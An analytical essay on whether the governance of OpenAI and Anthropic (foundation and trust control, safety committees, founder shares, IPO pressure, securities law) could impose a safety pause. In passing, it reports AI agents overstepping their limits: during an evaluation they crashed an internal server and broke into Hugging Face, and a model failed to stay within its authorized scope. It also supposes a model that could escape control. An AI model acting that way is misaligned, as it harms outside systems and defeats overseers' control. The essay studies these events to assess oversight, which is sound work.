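The California memorandum has no end date. Both sides must agree in writing to terminate it, and a San Francisco court hears disputes. But the Foundation's control lasts only as long as it keeps its Class N stock, which its board can give up. A future attorney general could also agree to end the memorandum. California must receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but OpenAI does not have to report when the committee halts a release or decides not to.

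### The Safety and Security Committee

The safety committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body whose members included Altman, according to OpenAI (2024). The Verge reported that he had left by mid-September. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee and the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the PBC board, so his appointment appears to meet the condition for a second separate director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

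The committee mostly oversees safety decisions that others make. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model.

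Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 partly rebuts this. He said that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. But OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or for how long, and management would have had little reason to resist delays of only a few days.

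### Who decided the halts of 2026

Public accounts attribute the halts of 2026 to OpenAI as a company. On 7 August it said it would slow development of its Astra model, as its framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause in some training (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The wider halt followed in September. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

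It is unclear whether the committee ordered any of these decisions, approved them or was only told about them. Its one clearly reported role came after July's attack on Hugging Face, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. The halts are good evidence that OpenAI's management will accept a short pause, but they provide little evidence about whether the committee could impose one against management's wishes.

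The attack suggests that the committee may learn of a danger too late. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff made these decisions within hours or days, whereas the committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff or that anyone told it about the earlier incidents.

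Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was responding to a question about safety research, so his answer is weak evidence of how he sees the safety committee.

Not For Private Gain also criticizes OpenAI for resuming its largest training run on 28 August and declaring Astra's cyber capabilities Critical on 1 September, before updating its framework to specify the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI had said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May it had published a separate, narrower framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53. That law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about what OpenAI took in every 13 minutes in the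 third quarter. The narrower framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, so OpenAI would probably not face a fine under SB 53 for breaking that commitment.

### Overlapping boards and dismissed staff

Before Christiano joined, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the PBC board. If the Foundation voted to replace the PBC's directors for refusing to halt a model, most of its directors would be voting to remove themselves from the PBC board. In October 2025 OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

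According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in companies that work with OpenAI. Taylor and Adam D'Angelo run companies that use its models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead banks that are OpenAI customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data center fund, which could lose money if a long pause reduced demand for data centers.

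An advantage of overlapping boards is that directors who attend PBC meetings know more about the business than outsiders would, but those directors also oversee OpenAI's spending on compute. Kolter and Christiano have no vote on that spending, so sunk costs should sway them less. In August 2024, according to OpenAI, the safety committee's members included D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all now sit on both boards. If all three are still on the committee, they could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

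The committee also depends on staff who are willing to report problems. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they may discuss with outside experts. They deny being the source of a leak to The Information. Their letter gives one side of a dispute, but they are the kind of people the committee needs to hear from when it considers a halt. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and the third had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe.

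### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI submitted a confidential registration statement in June 2026, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). In November, Brockman said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

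A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval under the California memorandum before it creates new stock that can vote for directors, apart from some Class B shares. The Foundation could give that approval if investors demanded it, though California would get 21 days' notice if the change removed the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that this right and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. A public prospectus would probably answer some of these questions, because OpenAI would have to describe its share classes and might have to publish its contract with the committee.

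Many more stockholders could sue, because the minimum holding would drop from 2% of the company to $2 million of shares. The mission-only rule would make a lawsuit against a safety halt even harder to win than at an ordinary PBC. The rule might help a stockholder who wanted a halt, if board minutes showed that directors had rejected one to protect profits.

A listing would also make the financial cost of a halt visible every day in the share price. Employees could sell their shares more easily, so they would have a more immediate reason to care about the price. The Foundation could sell shares to pay for grants, but if a halt cut the share price by half, each share it sold would raise half as much.

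## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and founder shares

Anthropic also lets a separate body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and don't sit on its board, so unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they could replace the company's directors without removing themselves. But the trust has no power to halt a model. Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other stockholder votes, and they can reportedly overrule the trust with employees' support.

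### The 2023 design

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust*, which exists to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people, as most trusts do. Its goal is to ensure that the company strikes the balance its public benefit status requires. Anthropic planned an early version in 2021 and introduced the final design in 2023, when it gave the trust Class T stock, a special class that lets the trust elect and remove directors.

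The trust would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years, whether or not it reached those milestones. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and thought young companies often work best with few people to consult.

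Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain steps that could greatly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Neither requirement would alert the trustees to the start of a dangerous training run.

Most changes to the trust needed the trustees' agreement, but "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without that agreement. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) called investors' ability to end the trust a "kill switch".

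Investors also received their own board seat in 2023, which Yasmin Razavi held in October 2026. If she did not approve certain share issues, existing investors gained protection against dilution. Under an earlier charter, some decisions needed approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board. A confidential agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether they included any that would affect a pause.

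### Trustees and directors in 2026

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does the job badly, but also one who presses for an unpopular pause.

Only one of the Trust's five original trustees, its chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained by late October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The fifth seat was empty. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined OpenAI's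 safety committee in September.

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in 2026 whether the trust really elects a majority of the board and answered "Kinda." In April, Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given trust-appointed directors a majority. The majority lasted until May, when Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned. According to loops, his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties.

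The trust's other two directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. KSL reported in October that Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee. It did not mention the committee having the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's safety committee has.

### Five classes of shares

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special share for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors who agreed were giving up influence, perhaps because they expected a listing to let them sell their shares.

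The public owns Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights but no votes. Anthropic put another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so if Amazon sold its shares to such buyers, they would generally gain votes.

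The other three classes carry votes but no right to profits. The trust holds the only Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Founder LLC, a company owned by the founders, holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters.

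| Class and holder | Elect directors | Dismiss the chief executive | Amend the charter | Dissolve the trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: public | Share 49.9% of the vote on three seats | No | Vote, but the founders can outvote them | No |
| N: partners | No | No | Only where the law gives them a vote | No |
| T: trust | Four seats | Only by electing directors who will | Can probably block changes that weaken its own share | Probably only with others' agreement |
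| F: founders | Decide three seats | No | Can supply the ordinary stockholder majority | Reportedly, with employees |
| E: employees | No general vote | No | Only on limited matters | Reportedly, with founders |

The board can dismiss the chief executive. It must also propose any charter amendment before stockholders vote on it.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but a founder can keep their vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. Issuing new shares doesn't reduce the 50.1%.

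The founders also vote through their Class A shares. They own about 240 million each, which together made up roughly 13% of the company at the listing. With the Class F share, this gives them about 56% of general votes, or somewhat more because Class N shares don't vote.

The general vote covers every director the trust doesn't choose, so the listing appears to have ended investors' right to their own board seat. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust can elect most of the board.

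### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

The founders can't overrule the trust with the Class F share alone, because its 50.1% doesn't count in elections for the trust's directors. An ordinary charter amendment wouldn't work either, because the board would have to propose it and the trust's directors hold most of the seats. Delaware law also gives a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its rights. The trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so it could block such an amendment.

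An override therefore has to rely on a rule already in the charter or the trust agreement. For example, the rule could cancel the Class T share, or allow new trustees, once the founders and employees had both voted for it. In the pre-listing charter, loops found no way for other stockholders to override the trust. One clause allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent, so loops concluded that the way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement. By 7 October, Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which could limit the trust's choice of directors.

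After a close reading of the October prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Judging by the share classes, four of the seven founders could cast the Class F vote for an override. The employees would presumably consent through Class E, whose limited voting rights would then include changes to the trust.

According to thezvi, employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the number of shares they have pledged to charity. This probably gives most of the voting power to early employees, who have had the most stock to pledge. They may care more about Anthropic's mission than recent hires do, but they have also worked with the founders the longest.

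How well the trust is protected depends on how large an employee vote is needed to remove it. If a simple majority is enough, founders backed by most of their senior staff could quickly remove an inconvenient trust. If the rule requires 80%, employees with just over a fifth of the votes could block its removal.

The prospectus covers the possibility that the trust loses its share. KSL reports that Anthropic wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if someone outside the trust obtained the Class T stock.

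### If management wants to pause and investors object

If Dario Amodei halted training for a year with the support of most of the board, and the share price halved, investors could respond in several ways, but they couldn't use their votes to restart training.

Investors could try to elect new directors. The Class F share decides the three seats that the trust doesn't fill, so investors need the founders to support them or to be deadlocked. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share follows the way the public's Class A votes split, according to Lichtenberg. This could happen if one founder had left and the other six were divided three to three. Investors could then win all three seats, but the four directors chosen by the trust could still outvote the new ones.

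Anthropic told investors that its structure could make unwanted mergers and takeover offers more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Even a hostile buyer that acquired every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote, and it would need the board's approval for a merger. Investors could also sue, but under public benefit corporation law they would have little chance of winning.

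Before the listing, a large enough supermajority of investors could have ended the trust. If thezvi is right, investors now need the founders and employees to end it, so they would have to persuade some of the people who had called for the pause.

Investors can sell their shares, although some could not at first. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, while the founders and holders of more than 0.5% agreed to wait up to a year. About 3.6 billion shares, or more than a quarter of the company, could be sold earlier. Investors can also refuse to provide new money, and partners can offer less compute. These actions make a pause more expensive but don't give anyone the power to end it.

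Investors may have the most influence through the founders' own wealth. At the 3 December share price, each founder's stake was worth about $29 billion. If the price halved, each would lose more than $14 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away four-fifths of their equity, so about $3 billion of that loss would be their own and the rest would fall on the causes they want to support. The loss to those causes might trouble them more, so a founder could honestly conclude that resuming training would do more good than continuing the pause.

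Four founders who wanted to resume training could replace the three directors they control, but they could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive only if at least one of the trust's directors joined them or they overruled the trust with employees' help. A pause that both the chief executive and the trust's directors support is therefore well protected, even against most of the other founders.

### If the trust wants a pause and management does not

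Suppose the trustees learn that a model in training could escape the company's control, but management believes its safeguards are good enough and refuses to stop. According to NDTV Profit, the trust can't order a halt or dismiss the chief executive. It has to work through the directors it elects. The times below are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees learn of the danger | Days to months | They rely on management, directors or staff to tell them |
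| The trustees agree to act | Days | Four trustees could split evenly |
| The trust's directors vote for a halt | Days | All four must agree |
| The trust replaces any who refuse | A day with candidates ready, otherwise months | Finding people who can judge the danger |
| The new board orders a halt | One to three weeks | New directors must inform themselves first |
| The board replaces the chief executive if he resists | Days to weeks | Finding a successor whom staff will follow |

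The trust's directors have a majority of only one. If one of them sides with management, the halt fails by four votes to three. If one of the trust's seats is empty, the vote could be tied at three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei could then have broken the tie and kept training going. The trust can therefore lose control of the board by leaving a seat vacant for months, as it did in 2026.

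The trust could remove a director quickly, because Delaware law lets stockholders act in writing without a meeting unless the charter forbids it, and the trust would need no other stockholder's consent. Finding a replacement is harder. More than four months after Kreps left, the trust had not filled his seat, although that search was not urgent. The trustees could avoid such a delay by choosing standby candidates in advance and checking them for conflicts of interest.

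The new directors could not simply vote as the trustees told them to, because they have their own legal duties. They could order a short halt while they studied the question. If the trust needed no replacements or had them ready, the whole process might take two to four weeks. Otherwise it could take longer than the roughly three months that a very large training run might last, and the model would be finished before the board voted.

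Management could then resist by appealing to staff, as Altman's supporters did at OpenAI in 2023. The founders could also ask employees to help them overrule the trust. In that case, Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked, as well as the option to leave.

This means employees would decide the outcome if the founders were united against the trust. The trustees would need to persuade employees, and might have to show them the evidence of danger before management framed the dispute as an attack on the founders. If the founders were divided, the trust would be much safer, because four of them would have to support an override.

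### When the founders leave

If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. At least five of the seven founders would have to leave for this to happen, and the founders' special vote would continue for about 18 months after the fifth departure.

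The Class T share has no end date. Once the Class E and F shares are gone, founders and employees can no longer use them to overrule the trust, and public stockholders gain the deciding vote on the seats the trust doesn't fill. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. An investor who wanted to end a pause might therefore need two or three annual elections to win those seats, and the trust's directors would still have a majority.

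The longer terms could also make it slower for the trust to replace directors. Under Delaware law, stockholders can normally remove a director from a board of this kind only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter says otherwise. The prospectus says that the trust can "generally" remove its directors. If the trust loses that power in the change, it might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who opposed a pause.

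### Critics and Anthropic's reply

thezvi writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this. The original five included Christiano, who founded a research center on AI alignment, while the four in office in October 2026 were best known for their work in global health, national security, economics and physics. They could hire technical advisers, but they would have to know when to ask for advice and whom to believe.

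The trust was also slow to use its power. Its predecessor was due to elect a first director in 2023, but Kreps joined only in 2024. The trust met the four-year deadline for a board majority, then lost that majority within weeks. No public account describes the trust removing a director or opposing management over a model. Management and the trustees may have agreed so far, the trustees may have settled disagreements in private, or they may be reluctant to challenge the founders.

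In 2023 Anthropic said the trust would stay out of day-to-day decisions and concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. It never presented the trust as a body that would review each model. It called the trust an "experiment" and defended the failsafe on the grounds that few people get such a design right on the first try. The trust's limited role is a reasonable answer to the complaint that it is not a technical safety body, but a less convincing answer to the complaint about empty seats, since the trust can do little about extreme events without enough directors.

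Former trustees have praised Anthropic. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said when he left the trust that he was impressed by how far the company's commitment to safety had endured as it grew. Anthropic published his comments in its own announcement, so they are weak evidence of how the trust would fare in a dispute.

In November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the company could suffer a crisis like OpenAI's. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The trust's indirect powers make a sudden dismissal of the chief executive less likely, but they also make it harder to impose an urgent pause that he opposes.

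According to Fortune, Fried and Reiter, who worry that mission-minded directors may sacrifice too much profit, preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's before the listing. The main difference Fortune reports is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. If that power now belongs to founders and employees, investors are less able to prevent a pause than they were when Fried and Reiter made the comparison. The trust is no safer from the founders, whose decisions it may one day need to overturn.

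## Public shareholders and securities law

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust that elects most of the board, but they set the share price. If a pause lowers that price, paying staff, raising money and buying other companies become more expensive. A listed company must also follow securities law, which punishes misleading statements about a pause rather than the pause itself.

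### Pressure without votes

Shareholders who can't win a vote can still influence a company, as Meta's did in 2022. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes, so other shareholders can't remove him. That October, the investment firm Altimeter published a letter asking him to cut staff costs by 20% and spend less on virtual reality. Days later, Meta's shares fell about 25% in a day after weak results, and within two weeks Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs, about 13% of the workforce. He did part of what investors wanted, though falling revenue also gave him his own reasons to save money. WGCU reported that Altimeter is also an early investor in Anthropic and asked for $5 billion of stock in Anthropic's listing.

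A fall in the share price affects employees first. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi. An employee's 10,000 shares would have been worth about $820,000 on 24 November and $1.21 million on 3 December. If a pause reversed that gain, some staff might leave, and Anthropic would have to promise new hires more shares to give them the same value.

A lower share price also makes new capital more expensive. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 413 million shares at $121 each, or about 826 million at half that price. It would also need to issue more shares to buy another company with stock. Anthropic's large cash reserve makes both problems less urgent, at least during a short pause.

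Listed companies report results every quarter, and investors compare those results with analysts' forecasts. The day after its listing, Anthropic was valued at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). At that multiple, most of the price depends on future growth.

A delay alone need not destroy much of that value. If a pause postponed all of Anthropic's future cash flows by six months and investors discounted them at 10% a year, the company would be worth about 5% less, or roughly $100 billion at a valuation of $2.2 trillion. The loss would be larger in practice because Anthropic would still have to pay for compute during the pause, and larger still if customers moved permanently to a rival. Investors who expect only a delay should therefore react much less strongly than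 those who think Anthropic is losing its lead.

### Research on listed companies

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, provides the best-known evidence that listed companies sacrifice long-term value for short-term results. They surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 others. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced value. The survey did not measure what executives actually did.

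A training pause would not necessarily hurt quarterly results, since the company would keep earning money from existing models. Safety research is more exposed to pressure over those results because it is discretionary spending with no obvious revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

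Companies that choose to list differ from those that don't, so Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared US companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the market falls soon after they file, so Bernstein used market movements in the two months after filing as a source of near-random variation in which companies listed. Listing reduced the quality of companies' later patents, measured by citations, by about 40%, but did not change the number of patents. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. Listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' technology.

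Other research is more favorable to listing. Acharya and Xu (2017) found that in industries that depend on outside finance, listed companies produced more and better patents than similar private ones. Feldman and colleagues (2021) used US tax returns and found that listed companies invested more than private ones, especially in research. Bernstein's method also assumes that a market fall affects later innovation only by stopping the listing, but the fall could make private funding harder to find.

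None of these studies measured safety decisions. Bernstein's finding about departures may be the most relevant, because a listing lets early employees sell their shares and leave. If the employees who leave are the ones who care most about safety, management may face less resistance if it decides against a pause.

### How markets reacted in 2026

On Saturday, 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and AI shares fell around the world on Monday. *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the Philadelphia index of chip companies fell 6% and Nvidia 3.5%. Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, fell 8%, while Meta and Amazon each fell just over 1.4%.

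Many of these figures come from early trading. Vedomosti's *Почему призыв затормозить ИИ привел к распродажам сектора* (2026) reports falls of 0.03% for Nvidia, 1.74% for Oracle and 10.72% for SoftBank, which had been down as much as 13.2%, so some of the early losses may have reversed.

There was other news besides the essay. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not list in 2026, which was bad for SoftBank, its largest investor. Bond yields were at multi-year highs, and investors were already worried about debt and circular financing. Some doubted there would be a slowdown. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called the warnings "hype and puffery".

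Shares in companies that rent out data centers and chips also fell sharply. On 17 September, Insider Monkey's *Bernstein Flags CoreWeave as Most Exposed to an AI Training Slowdown* reported that the research firm Bernstein had named CoreWeave as the company with the most to lose from a slowdown in AI training. That is plausible, given CoreWeave's debts and its dependence on a few AI customers.

Later falls had less to do with safety.

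| Date in 2026 | What fell | Main explanation in reports |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | SoftBank about 11%; chip companies about 6% in early trading | Calls for a slowdown, OpenAI's delayed listing, bond yields and debt |
| Mid-October | CoreWeave up to 28% in a week | Its debt and rising interest rates |
| Thursday after the November midterms | Neoclouds more than 10% in a day | Fear that Congress would restrict data centers |
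| Week of Anthropic's listing | Three neoclouds 12% to 24% | No clear trigger |
| Night of 3–4 December | CoreWeave 6%; Oracle 4.1% | OpenAI's flat revenue |

The October figure comes from CzechCrunch's *Bývalí těžaři krypta pohánějí AI revoluci*, which notes that yields on ten-year US government bonds had just reached their highest level in two decades. OpenAI had resumed training by then but had not announced it, so some investors may have thought training was still halted.

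After the midterms, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028, according to Lahiri's *CoreWeave and Nebius Tumble 15%*. Shares of Amazon and other large cloud companies initially rose because investors thought their existing data centers would become more valuable. A halt to construction makes existing chips scarcer, while a halt to training reduces demand for them, so the two can affect the same company differently. In the week of Anthropic's listing, neocloud stocks fell again, this time without a clear trigger, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Stocks Extend Neocloud Selloff As Anthropic IPO Rally Fades*.

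The December fall is a better guide to how investors might react to a long halt in releases, because it followed evidence that OpenAI had stopped growing. *OpenAI's $50B Revenue Plateau Sparks Selloff* (Prior, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom lost between 3.7% and 5.6% overnight. Anthropic fell 4.5%, even though OpenAI's customers might have been moving to it.

OpenAI's halts offer little direct evidence because OpenAI has no public share price. The September sell-off is clearer evidence, but investors were reacting to the idea of all developers slowing down, so it doesn't show how one developer's share price would change if only that developer paused.

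### Anthropic's listing and its share price

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its target range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, 17% above the listing price. Buyers knew about Anthropic's earlier training delay and Amodei's promise that morning to pace its work, so they evidently accepted the risk of a pause at that price. They may have thought a long pause unlikely. Nobody knows what they would have paid without the promise.

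Anthropic's shares then fell for three trading days in a row. On 20 November they were down about 10% at $87.28, during a wider sell-off linked to doubts about AI spending, data center politics and Nvidia's leadership. On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and its shares jumped nearly 30%, but Anthropic's fell 1.4%. On 24 November Anthropic's shares lost 6.6% and closed below the listing price for the first time, while the Nasdaq fell 1.4%, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026).

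*Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that Amodei sold more than 3.37 million shares for over $280 million the day after the debut. That is about $83 a share, the IPO price, and the seven founders together sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. His sale was therefore probably part of the offering, not a sign that he had lost confidence once trading began.

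Anthropic's share price rose about 48% from its 24 November close to a record $121.04 by 3 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Some of the demand came from index funds, which must buy the shares in the index they track. MSCI added Anthropic to its indexes at the end of November, and JPMorgan expected more than $12 billion of purchases before the shares join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December. *Anthropic Aktie* puts the company's market value at about $1.6 trillion. The higher figure of $2.2 trillion includes shares Anthropic may still have to issue.

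None of these reports attributes the falls or the recovery to a pause. Swings this large would make it hard for outsiders to measure how a short pause affected the price. Directors also should not assume that a 5% fall on the day they announce a pause reflects investors' judgment of it.

### What a listed company must say about a pause

US law does not require a company to publish all important information immediately. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements and half-truths about *material* facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors who sue must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused their loss.

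In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter. Suppose a board thinks there is a 30% chance it will halt releases for six months at a cost of $15 billion. The expected cost is $4.5 billion, so the possible halt may well be material. Even so, the board can usually stay silent while it decides. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the court confirmed that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence, even if another rule required disclosure, though the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still act against a company that breaks such a rule.

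Silence becomes dangerous when an earlier or later statement makes it misleading.

| Situation | Must the company disclose it? | What could lead to a fraud suit |
|---|---|---|
| The board is considering a pause | Usually not | Saying that no delay is under discussion |
| Staff halt one training run for two weeks | Usually not, if it barely affects the business | Saying that training has continued without interruption |
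| A halt will delay the next model by six months | Probably in the next quarterly report; Nasdaq rules may require it sooner | Repeating the old release date |
| The company withdraws a model with large sales | Probably promptly | Blaming a technical fault when the reason is safety |
| A model breaks into computer systems | Within four business days of finding it material, if it counts as a cyber incident at the company | Describing a known break-in as only a possibility |

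Anthropic would find it hard to argue that a long release halt was immaterial. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. The company released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic said its call for a slower pace mainly concerned future models that could fully automate AI research.

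A company cannot give important news only to favored investors. It can tell suppliers or outside evaluators who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so it could renegotiate a compute contract before announcing a pause. Employees who know about the pause can't trade until the news is public. The announcement can leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

### How risk factors help

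A prospectus must describe the main risks of buying the shares. Anthropic used 93 of its 335 pages for this, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warned investors that its purpose might lead it to delay or give up opportunities, and that the founders' control could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests and reduce the value of their shares, The Indian Express reported. An investor who lost money in a safety pause would therefore struggle to claim that Anthropic had not disclosed the possibility.

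Warnings in a prospectus matter most in lawsuits over the listing itself. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A 1995 law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering. Courts can still find that specific warnings kept a prospectus from being misleading.

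Section 11 also limits damages to losses below the $83 listing price. If a pause cut Anthropic's shares from $121 to $85, investors would have no section 11 damages, despite the 30% fall. If the price fell to $60, the maximum would be $23 for each of the 1.127 billion shares sold, or about $26 billion. Anthropic would owe that much only if the prospectus was misleading and the company could not show that any of the fall had another cause.

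A warning is less useful if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had found a flaw in its Google+ social network that exposed users' data. A federal appeals court let investors sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic avoided this mistake by stating that its models had already behaved in unintended ways.

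Promises about safety carry their own legal risk. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. If Anthropic repeated Amodei's promise while training a model that its staff considered unsafe, investors could bring a similar complaint after an accident. A court might find the promise too vague to support a claim, but a specific statement, such as that the company had completed a particular test, would be easier to challenge.

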